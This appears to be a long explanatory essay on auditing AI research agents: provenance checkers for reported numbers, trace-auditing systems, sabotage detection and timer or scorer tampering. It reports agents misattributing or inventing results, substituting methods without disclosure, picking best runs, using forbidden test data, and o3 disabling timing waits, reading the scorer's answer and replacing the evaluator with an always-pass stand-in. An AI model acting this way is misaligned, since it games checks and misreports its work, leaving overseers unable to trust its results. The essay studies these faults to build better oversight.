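Invented numbers often pass as well. Suppose a folder holds 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent makes up a value with three decimal places. Each result has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of rounding to that value, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. The rate is similar in real folders. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted each reported number slightly, to a value that was certainly wrong, 88 per cent of the shifted values matched something in the files.

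This also weakens the figure of four in five. If most wrong values turn up in the files by coincidence, most invented ones would too, and an annotator would usually have to label them "wrong source". An agent that had made up every unsupported number could therefore produce a split similar to the one in the table. One paper gave a figure of 1.57 for the extra operations in a quantum circuit, and the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which doesn't show where the agent got the number.

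Many of the numbers match values closely related to the claim, such as the same metric for the baseline, or one seed's value instead of the average. Coincidence would not often produce matches like these, so they are the better evidence for misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few matches with unrelated lines. They are probably right that misplaced numbers are more common than invented ones in this benchmark, but "four in five" is best read as the share of unsupported numbers that appear somewhere in the files.

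### How the checker works

A useful check has to establish provenance, the documented path from a reported result to the data and steps that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to do part of this without using a language model.

The checker first extracts every number with a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent from the paper's source text. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and the evaluation leaves out numbers with only one significant digit. If a number is in a sentence, the checker also keeps the surrounding 160 characters. If it is in a table, the checker keeps the row label, column heading and caption.

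The checker then indexes the values in result files and logs. It does not count the paper, the agent's notes or the code as evidence, because an agent can type a number there without running anything. Each indexed value keeps the words attached to it, such as a file path, a column heading or the rest of a log line. The checker sets aside bulk data such as long arrays, since reported averages are seldom copied directly from them.

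Next it collects every remaining entry that rounds to the reported number. An entry of 0.87487 matches 0.8749, for example. It scores each match by the words that the two contexts share:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either context × words in the paper's context)

Long, generic labels share words with almost any sentence, so the formula lowers their scores by counting the words in either context. The checker keeps the highest score, which must be at least 0.12.

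In a folder full of similar results, a high score can still be luck. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are values near the reported one, while keeping the paper's words the same. For 0.4583 the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. It then calculates:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) ÷ 11

If every decoy scores lower, p is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is under the limit of 0.1. If one decoy ties, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails the test.

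A number is "certified" if it passes both tests, "unattributed" if it has a match but fails either test, and "untraced" if it has no match outside the bulk data. The team fixed the two limits before labelling any numbers, so it could not have tuned them to the labels.

### A number from the wrong run

An invented example shows the score's uses and limits. An agent compares a new adaptive solver with an older fixed-step one and writes, "On the turbine problem, the adaptive solver reaches a mean error of 0.0412." In its files, the adaptive solver's mean error on that problem is 0.0587, and 0.0412 came from a run of the fixed-step solver.

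Without its short words, the sentence has seven words to match: turbine, problem, adaptive, solver, reaches, mean and error. The score depends on which run produced the number.

| Entry containing 0.0412 | Words attached to it | Shared words | Words in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed solver, pump problem | run, pump, fixed, step, error | 1 | 11 | 1 / √(11 × 7) = 0.11 |
| Fixed solver, turbine problem | turbine, fixed, solver, mean, error | 4 | 8 | 4 / √(8 × 7) = 0.53 |
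| Adaptive solver, turbine problem (if the claim were true) | turbine, adaptive, solver, mean, error | 5 | 7 | 5 / √(7 × 7) = 0.71 |

A plain search would accept 0.0412 in every row. The checker rejects the pump result because its score falls just short of 0.12. But it would certify the fixed solver's result on the turbine unless a decoy scored as high, because that entry differs from the right one by a single word. Crediting a new method with its rival's performance is one of the most misleading mix-ups an agent could make. The checker shows the entry behind each certificate, so a person who looked would see the word "fixed".

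### What a certificate is worth

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 84 to 97). The other seven made up 13 per cent of the unsupported numbers, a much smaller share than plain searching accepted. On eight submissions that the team had held back until the rules were final, the checker's precision was 27 out of 29.

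Most of the improvement on the labelled numbers comes from the word score, and the decoys add no precision there. But the decoys help catch wrong values, so they are the better protection against an agent that invents a number. With the word score alone, the checker would certify 19 per cent of the deliberately shifted numbers, and with both tests it certifies 1.3 per cent.

The trade-off is low coverage, since the checker certifies only 23 per cent of a paper's results after weighting. Of the 126 labelled results it did not certify, 80 were traceable and 46 were not, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for nearly two in three.

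The team looked at 37 numbers that the checker had missed even though they were traceable, so these misses are not evidence that the agent was dishonest. In 13 cases the checker found the right entry but the entry's score was too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the words about the others reduced the overlap. In 18, another entry scored higher, and in the remaining six, a decoy scored as well as the real value.

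Language models can fill part of the gap. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, too many to rely on its judgement alone. Of the 129 labelled results not used in tuning, the model and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. The checker should probably certify what it can, with a model sorting the rest for human review.

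The team also ran the checker on the 14,577 numbers in 99 of the 135 submissions. On average it certified 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers (based on only four papers), 63 per cent in GPT-5.6-Sol's, and between 8 and 17 per cent in those of the other seven agents. The official judge scored Claude Opus 5.5 almost as high as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of Claude's numbers. The judge applied about 2.4 criteria on number tracing to each submission, so it may have checked a few headline results that the agent had got right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because testing it would take more hand-labelled numbers from that agent.

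### Code that does not do what the paper describes

A number can come from the run that the agent names and still mislead if the program did not follow the stated method. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in *Beyond Execution* with ABE-Ralph, a system they released in August 2026 that guides an agent through reproducing a published machine-learning experiment and audits the result. Before the agent writes any code, the system turns the original paper into a list of requirements, such as the data set, the essential parts of the model and the baselines. Afterwards it checks the numbers, the structure of the code, and whether the logs and code fit the paper's argument.

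The team reports that 93 per cent of the runs executed robustly. Even so, 17 of the 30 had at least one of five faults.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | It tested one of three required configurations |
| It changed the procedure without saying so | 6 | A pretrained model would not download, so it trained one from scratch |
| It replaced the core method | 5 | A text generator failed, so it looked up matching strings |
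| A small-scale run reversed the conclusion | 4 | Simple models beat the one that the original paper favoured |
| It saved correct results under the wrong names | 2 | The auditing software could not find the scores |

Yu and colleagues call all of these "methodological hallucinations", but the string lookup is far more serious than a wrongly named result, which is a filing error. The lookup matched the expected scores although the agent had trained nothing. Tracing those scores would not have exposed the problem, because they came from the right file in the right run and were correctly labeled.

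Checking the numbers contributed little to the audit. Switching that check off lowered the system's average quality score of 44.2 by 0.7 points, compared with 5.5 points for the check on the paper's argument. ABE-Ralph's own checks also determined which runs counted as clean, so the total of 17 depends on how good those checks are.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 188 agent-written reports with code and could audit 96 of them, with people making the final judgements. For most of the others, a data set or trained model was unavailable. Running the code reproduced the reported result in 33 of the 96, but in eight of those 33, the code or the experiment did not match the report. For example, one agent credited an improvement to a set of added features when its program used a different technique.

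All eight would have passed the standard test of reproducibility, which is to rerun the code. The human audit found only one case of results typed directly into the code and no invented data sets. That fits the low count of typed-in values in *Into the Unknown*, although leaving out half the reports may have removed some of the worst ones.

### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

Even when the number, the run and the method all match, the agent may explain the result wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave agents a simulated light detector. They had to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 by two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the agent obtained a result that held up on the data it presented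 but defended it with a claim that its own data contradicted. (The abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives 4 of 8, perhaps because it includes an attempt whose result also failed.)

Three of the Claude attempts made the same mistake. Each agent measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20 to 25 per cent of an event's own time span. At ten metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. An electron event at that distance contained about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so a few were likely to arrive very late. These late photons stretched the time span, so most of the others fell within its first quarter. When Eulig recalculated the share with a fixed window of one nanosecond, it was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The agents' own files contained the data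 showing that they had the order backwards.

An agent may check its instructions against the evidence without checking its own explanation. In another attempt, the instructions included a false hint about electrons. The agent tested the hint against the data and correctly rejected it, as did all five agents that received it. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified the choice by claiming that the muon's path alone should spread the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at ten metres.

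Eulig suggests using the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a distance that the agent did not use to support it, then comparing the prediction with the data. This flagged four of the seven cases. The fixed-window calculation flagged the other three, but someone must know the right measure in advance, which is seldom possible in new research. Eulig classified all the attempts alone and designed both tests afterwards, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many they would catch elsewhere. A wrong explanation would also pass the prediction test if its predictions happened to be correct at every distance tried.

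## How well do auditors find faults when they can read an agent's whole trace?

An agent's trace is the whole record of its work. It includes the result files, the code and its earlier versions, the logs that the agent's programs wrote as they ran, and the transcript (the ordered text of the agent's instructions, messages, commands and their results). An auditor with the whole trace can see what the agent tried and discarded before it wrote the paper.

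Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much reading the whole trace helps auditors find faults. They studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from a prompt to a finished paper. The team invented a problem so that the underlying language models would not have already encountered it online. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system must write a program that predicts the answer for new rows.

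The team looked for four faults: choosing easy data sets to test on, letting test data leak into training, choosing a flattering measure of success, and trying many versions but reporting only the one with the best test score.

Luo and colleagues controlled the task, which let them test for leakage by secretly reversing 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a properly tested program can score only about 80 per cent, so a much higher score indicates a problem. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100 per cent in four of its 20 runs, after replacing the data it had received with a subset or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another, and mentioned neither in its papers. The team found the substitutions in the code and logs.

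Auditors could also use the logs to clear a system of suspicion. The team defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one would look worse. When the prompt listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory used only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score. The logs showed that the system had made this arbitrary choice while planning, before it had any results, so it wasn't cherry-picking.

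### With and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested an automated auditor based on a 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault. The auditor judged each project from its paper alone, and also from the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, paper alone | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
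|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable test data sets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80% | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measure | 49% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the best test score | 53.5% | 70% | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% | 47% | 78% | 30% |

Accuracy is the share of projects the auditor judged correctly. Half the projects were faulty, so random guessing would give 50 per cent. The auditor did hardly better than that when given only the paper.

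The F1 score combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the auditor's accusations that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the logs and code, the auditor found about 313 of the 400 faulty projects and wrongly accused about 120 of the 400 clean ones. Its recall was 313 ÷ 400 = 0.78, its precision was 313 ÷ 433 = 0.72, and its F1 was 0.75. With the paper alone, its F1 was 0.48. An auditor that accused every project would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so the rise in F1 exaggerates the improvement. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it rose from chance level to about three in four.

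Three of the four faults were practically invisible in the paper. The exception was the choice of test data, which a paper has to name. A system that reports its best test score leaves the other scores out of the paper, so an auditor needs the logs to find them. Leakage happens in the code that divides the data, and Luo and colleagues say the code was especially useful for finding it. But their main comparison added logs and code together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

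The two systems rarely produced leakage or misleading measures on their own, so the team inserted examples by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the auditor did best on leakage.

The auditor judged the same projects with and without the extra records, whereas Carlisle compared two different groups of trials. The team also knew the right answers, so the improvement almost certainly comes from the records.

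The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 projects have a given fault. At the overall rates in the table, the auditor would find 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 projects without it, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, though, and a current one would probably do better.

### The best of many runs

Both research systems produce several candidate experiments and use an automatic scoring step to choose which to develop or report. To find out what drives the choice, Luo and colleagues collected five candidates from each of 20 projects. Each set of five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores only, so that the best candidate on the other data had the worst test result.

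Researchers are supposed to keep test data for a final check, so the reversal should not have affected which candidate the systems chose. But after it, Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 43.5 per cent of trials, down from 78.5 per cent, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the bottom candidate in 49 per cent, up from zero.

For example, if an agent runs a useless method ten times on a data set, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the average. If the agent picks the best run for each data set, the method will seem to help on all of them. An auditor would have to see the other nine runs to discover the problem, because each reported number comes from the right method and the right file, and a check for misattributed numbers would find nothing wrong.

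More recent agents have done much the same. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presented InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that matched the improvement from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that improvement despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, according to a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026).

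According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Owen found that agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each data set, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

The transcripts also showed that the agents were aware of the practice. In the Schön inquiry, missing records made it hard to tell a mistake from a deception. But when an agent notes in its transcript that it is picking the best run and then leaves this out of its report, the omission is hard to explain as a mistake.

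### Two agents read one trace

Luo and colleagues told their auditor which fault to look for. Auditing a long trace is harder when the auditor doesn't know what might be wrong with it. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system for that harder task, with a list of 14 types of violation, from false claims of novelty to misdescribed experiments.

To test the system, 17 AI researchers annotated 60 traces that averaged 797 steps. For each violation, they described what the agent had done, chose a type and cited the lines that showed it. In half the traces, the agent had worked on a question from a published paper that one of the annotators had submitted, and that person annotated the trace.

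RIDAR divides the audit between two agents, which run on models from different companies so that neither favours its own judgements. The Analyzer, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, reads the trace one segment at a time. It keeps notes on the task's goals, its constraints and every result, and answers 22 questions about the segment's experiments, plans, claims and sources. One question is whether each reported number comes from the metric, data and run named in its label. When the Analyzer finds a possible violation, it submits a proposal that cites the line numbers.

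The Verifier, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, looks up the evidence and accepts or challenges each proposal. If a proposal covers several separate acts, the Verifier splits it and assigns each act a type. At the end, it reads the whole trace to find violations that the Analyzer missed. A conventional program supervises both agents by making the Analyzer cover every segment, checking line references and numbers, and keeping the audit open until the agents have resolved every proposal. Neither agent may run the project's code, because the audit concerns what happened in the original run.

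About seven in eight of RIDAR's findings matched a human annotation (87.1 per cent precision), and it found five in six of the violations that people had marked (83.3 per cent recall). Much of this recall came from extra findings that the Verifier made by reading the trace itself. Without them, precision rose to 93.2 per cent but recall fell to 38.9 per cent. Replacing GPT-5.6-Sol with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, lowered recall by 29 percentage points. An auditor that reads a complete trace only once, or reads it badly, evidently still misses many violations.

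The scores measure agreement with human annotators, so if RIDAR found a real violation that they had missed, it would count as a false alarm. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided which findings matched which annotations. RIDAR's F1 was 85.2 per cent for finding the right act but 72.5 per cent when the type of violation also had to match, partly because it sometimes combined two violations in a single finding.

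### Missing runs and misdescribed runs

With a whole trace, an auditor can often separate an invented result from a false description of a real one. RIDAR's auditors look for a record of the work that the agent describes:

- If no program run produced the result, or the trace contains no sign of an experiment that the agent reports, the violation is "result fabrication".
- If the agent did the work but the code, logs or results contradict its description, the violation is "scientific reporting manipulation".
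- If the records neither support nor contradict a sweeping claim, the violation is "contribution inflation".

Reporting manipulation covers much of what a misconduct committee would call falsification, as well as misattributed numbers. In one example, an agent using Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max combined several image classifiers to identify plant diseases. To check whether its choice of classifiers was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of its data. One classifier appeared in 38 of them, but two others in only 25 and 22. The agent later added a fourth classifier without repeating the analysis. It stated in its final report that the selected core had appeared in more than 90 per cent of the resamples.

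The agent had run the stability analysis, so this was not fabrication. But its claim was true of only one classifier, and the analysis never included the final combination. An auditor can establish this because the trace preserves the counts and the order of events.

A run's absence from the trace is good evidence of fabrication only if the trace would have recorded the run had it happened. Otherwise, a missing log file could make honest work look fabricated.

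### What counts as a violation

Siow and colleagues then applied RIDAR to 300 more traces, from six combinations of model and agent software on 50 tasks. It found a total of 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the traces. Traces from full research projects averaged 17.6 violations, compared with 7.2 for prediction contests and 6.0 for mathematical optimisation problems. The most common types were reporting manipulation (1,541 findings) and contribution inflation (741).

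The near-universal rate depends on a very broad definition of a violation, which covers anything that widens "the gap between apparent success and actual validity". Inventing a paper and giving the wrong year for a real one both count as "citation fabrication". The Analyzer must not dismiss a concern because it is minor, the agent disclosed it or the attempt failed. The Verifier can dismiss it if the agent later corrected the problem, stopped after recognising it, or had presented the claim as an inference. Disclosure in the final report can narrow a finding, but it does not excuse a claim that is still overstated.

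Some violations are mild. In one of the team's examples, an agent developed a faster way for language models to generate text and found that it made better use of stored calculations than one rival method. The agent had also entered a figure for another rival, but deleted it after realising that it had never taken the measurement. It then called its method "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders". That claim is too strong, but many human authors have written sentences like it.

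More seriously, in 88 per cent of the prediction contests, the agent either let test data influence its method or exploited the way the scoring program worked. Undisclosed changes to the evaluation code are a separate type. The team had made some violations easy to commit so that it could observe them. It left the test answers in a folder that the agents could open but were told not to use, and it set time limits without enforcing them. The rates may therefore be higher than in a well-secured environment.

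False alarms also make a high rate likely. If 13 per cent of the findings are wrong, each trace has about 1.7 false findings on average. If these were spread at random, roughly 80 per cent of traces would have at least one finding even if every agent had behaved perfectly. A human project might also have at least one finding if someone checked every step against the same 22 questions. The rate of 299 in 300 is therefore a poor measure of how dishonest agents are. The mix of violations is more informative, and it is consistent with the frequent mismatches between paper and code in *Into the Unknown*. It seems safe to conclude that agents often misdescribe their work.

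### How the trace is organised

An auditor may have all the evidence and still fail to find it. In November 2026, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues) compared traces from three systems that had worked on the same problem, classifying stars whose brightness varies. The team's own system, also called DiscoveryAgent, divides research into separate queries. For each query, it saves the question, a written report of the result and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. Kosmos, another automated scientist, left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. A general-purpose coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and data.

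Using five different selections of claims, the team took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. Auditors based on GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to identify the altered claims. They scored an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's trace and did worse with the other two systems' traces.

When the auditors had only the reports, the F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Half the claims were false, so accusations made at random would be right about half the time. If the auditors' accusations were at least that reliable, an F1 of 0.268 means they missed more than four in five of the false claims.

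The errors that auditors missed help to explain the differences between traces:

| Trace | Alteration | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Share of stars with data from one colour filter raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes of star reduced from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Warning about reusing validation data removed | 0 of 3 |

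The trace contained the evidence in every case. The true figure for the colour filter was in a file that the obvious summary only referenced, and the confusion rate was in a notebook's output instead of the main results table. The coding agent's summaries mixed scores from different versions of its model. The evidence for the missing warning was spread across several experiments, and nothing linked them.

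A well-organised trace also partly made up for a weaker auditor. Two less capable models did almost as well as GPT-5.6-Sol on DiscoveryAgent's trace, but fell further behind on the others. Queen and colleagues were testing their own system. The altered claims also differed between reports, but the result held when the team allowed for the type and difficulty of the alterations. The task was fairly easy in one respect, because the team changed only the reports and the correct value was still in the trace.

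A small experiment with human reviewers had a similar result. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the team had inserted into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved checkpoints and an AI auditor that could answer questions about them. Reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 inserted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the checkpoints and how much from the auditor, and four people per group is very few. Still, the four reviewers without either found only one inserted error in total, so publishing code is probably not enough to let a busy reviewer catch such errors.

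The AI auditor also found a fault that nobody had planted. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data against its instructions. The auditor traced the agent's cached predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, blocked access to the data and reran the later rounds. Bell Labs could not have returned to an untainted stage of Schön's work.

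### The cost of reading

The median trace in Siow and colleagues' set of 300 contained 185 tool calls, each a single request to do something such as run a program or edit a file. The longest contained 2,816. At one minute per call, a person would need about three hours to read the median trace, roughly what Carlisle spent on a trial with a spreadsheet. The longest would take 47 hours, almost as long as the 48-hour limit on the agents' research.

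*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking becomes the bottleneck once agents can produce research easily. It proposes judging research agents partly on "audit effort", alongside how many claims have evidence attached, how well that evidence supports them and how openly the agent presents conflicting evidence. A sensible test of audit effort would require checking a result to take far less work than doing the research, because otherwise an auditor might as well repeat the study. Reading the longest traces line by line would clearly fail that test.

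Automated auditors reduce the work, but someone still has to decide what to do about their findings. Spending five minutes on each of RIDAR's 3,964 findings would take one person about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. Ranking the findings by seriousness would help, since an invented experiment deserves more attention than a wrong publication year. Linking each claim to its source would also help, because an auditor would no longer have to search the whole trace for every number.

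Another way to save effort is to correct faults while the agent is still working. Siow and colleagues built a version of RIDAR that monitors a running agent and sends it feedback. Across 60 pairs of runs, an average of 9.4 violations remained at the end with monitoring, compared with 14.9 without it. The full version of RIDAR counted the violations using the same Analyzer model and questions as the monitor, so some of the improvement may come from agents adapting to that particular auditor.

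In eight of the pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. The monitor missed 85 per cent of the violations that remained in those eight monitored runs. It had no Verifier, and some violations can be found only by comparing the final report with everything before it. So although monitoring can reduce the number of faults in a finished trace, an auditor still needs to read the trace.

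### Deliberate deception

Most of the faults in these studies were unplanned. Nobody had told the agents to deceive an auditor, and the agents often left contradictory evidence in their own logs. Queen and colleagues altered claims on purpose but left the underlying trace intact. Luo and colleagues caution that their methods may not work on adversarial faults, or on faults that never appear in the logs.

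*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people given full records of research projects did little better than chance at identifying the ones that had been deliberately corrupted. The detection rates for unplanned faults are therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor would catch an agent that was trying to mislead. Such an agent is a closer parallel to Schön and Stapel than one that makes unplanned errors.

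## What does the record show when an agent edits its script, time limit or evaluation code?

An agent that writes its own programs can often also change the code that measures them. An undisclosed change of this kind resembles Stapel's altered files at Groningen, which the committees could expose where someone else had kept an earlier copy. When an agent does the research, that second copy can come from the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands, enforces limits and usually writes the log.

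### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, the first version of one of the systems that Luo and colleagues later tested. The announcement included a short section of "bloopers". In one run, the agent edited its experiment script in a way that made the script launch itself endlessly. In another, the experiments hit a time limit, and the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. A screenshot of its notes shows that the run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, or two hours.

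Sakana described its system as "modifying and launching its own execution script" and recommended running it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. The code Sakana released supports a milder reading. In that version, the agent's job was to repeatedly edit one file, experiment.py. A separate harness file ran the experiment after each edit, and the agent apparently could not change the harness.

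The time check in the screenshot uses a variable that also appears in the released experiment templates, and it looks nothing like the harness's own time limit. So the agent probably changed a limit inside the file Sakana had asked it to edit. The released prompts don't mention the limit or forbid changing it, though an earlier version might have. The relaunch looks like a misunderstanding too. In the prompt, Sakana told the agent that "we will run the command" after each change and that the change must use the command's format. The agent seems to have taken this to mean that its script should run the command.

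How much the record shows depends on where the time limit is set. Suppose an agent raises a two-hour limit to three hours in its experiment file, and the run then takes two and a half. An auditor could find the change by comparing the saved file with the original template, and the harness's log would show the true running time. If the agent had instead rewritten the harness, which stops late runs and records how long they take, a log with no overrun would not prove that the run finished within the limit. The final score would not reveal the change in either case, because a model that trains for longer may score only a little better.

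Sakana's team noticed both edits. Outsiders can't determine what happened, because they have only screenshots of a few lines of code, and these don't match anything in the experiment logs Sakana released. They are in much the same position as a physicist with one of Schön's printed graphs. Sakana may still have the original files, since it wrote that it stores every file the system executes.

### Timers and scorers that o3 changed

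METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, describes clearer cases in its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model from that year. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring or the set-up instead of doing the task.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The main processor hands work to the graphics processor and carries on immediately, so the timing code must wait for the graphics processor to finish before it reads the clock. o3's program disabled this wait. It also searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, and returned it. The result was therefore correct and seemed to take almost no time.

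In another task, o3 changed how its program tested equality, so when the scorer compared o3's answer with the right one, it compared 1 with 1. When METR asked for a solver for programming contests, o3 replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success. Its solver produced a minimal program for each problem and scored 100 per cent.

o3 made these changes in memory, while the programs were running. The scorer's file on disk stayed as it was, so a check for altered files would have found nothing. The evidence was in o3's own code and in the transcript, where it was easy to read. A comment in the graphics program called it an "ultra-fast solution" and explained that it did no work if it could see the reference answer.

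### What a second clock adds

An invented example shows how different parts of a trace would record a false timer. A program takes 2.0 seconds to run. Its timing code reads the clock, starts the work, waits for it to finish, reads the clock again and prints the difference. An agent then deletes the wait, so the code takes the second clock reading before the work has finished.

| Record | Who produces it | What it contains after the edit |
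|---|---|---|
| Program output | The agent's code | 0.001 seconds |
| Code history | Usually git, in the agent's own folder | One version with the wait and a later one without it |
| Transcript | The harness | The command that deleted the wait |
| Harness clock | The harness | 2.0 seconds |

(Git is the program that most developers use to save successive versions of their code.)

The apparent speed-up is 2.0 ÷ 0.001, or 2,000 times, which most readers would question. If the agent had instead multiplied the measured time by 0.8, the program would print 1.6 seconds, a believable improvement of 20 per cent. Nobody could tell from the score that it was false, but the harness clock would still show 2.0 seconds.

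The harness clock also counts the time a program takes to start. If start-up takes 0.5 seconds and the program then runs for 2.0, the harness records 2.5 seconds, whether the program prints the correct 2.0 or a false 1.6. The gap between the harness time and the printed time is 0.5 seconds in the first case and 0.9 in the second. An auditor would have to know the usual start-up time to recognize that the larger gap is suspicious, and could easily miss a smaller edit.

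A second clock would not have been enough to catch o3, because its graphics program really was fast. The program skipped the work and used the scorer's answer. To prevent this, the scorer has to keep its answer where the program cannot read it, for example on another machine.

An agent can also move work outside the timed part of a program without changing the timer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in a programming task with known flaws, did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its code to the test cases. An accurate time for that function would still give a misleading impression of the program's speed.

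### How METR found the runs

METR used two methods to look for reward hacking. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, its staff read the runs with abnormally high scores. In three families of tasks where they found cheating this way, they then read every run and found far more of it, because many attempts to cheat had failed and had not produced high scores. On HCAST, a separate collection of tasks, scores cannot exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so a perfect score is not suspicious. For these tasks, METR had another language model read the transcripts and flag possible cases. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people checked the flagged runs.

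METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's HCAST runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent, and on one RE-Bench task o3 did it in every run. METR suggested that this was because RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The tasks may also have been harder. Siow and colleagues found that later agents exploited test cases or the evaluator in 48.3 per cent of their optimisation runs.

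METR compared its two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases. The language model found two more that the search for high scores had missed, and the search found one that the language model had missed. These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many cases there were altogether. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals that they have caught and released:

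estimated total = (found by high score × found by language model) ÷ found by both = (3 × 4) ÷ 2 = 6

The two methods together found five cases, so they may have missed about one. But the formula assumes that the methods miss cases independently, and both probably miss subtle ones, so the true number could well be higher. Five cases are also too few for a firm estimate.

The transcripts also help to show whether o3 misunderstood its task, as The AI Scientist may have done. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when told the work would help scientists do research with real consequences.

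METR's human testers could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. In rare cases, testers failed to start their clock on time. A clock they did not control would have recorded the actual time in these cases too.

### How often different models exploit a task

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) compares models from several companies in eight settings, three of them involving code. The paper uses "specification gaming" to mean an action that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend. None of the settings has the agent edit a timer or scorer, so the results describe a wider tendency to exploit a task's rules.

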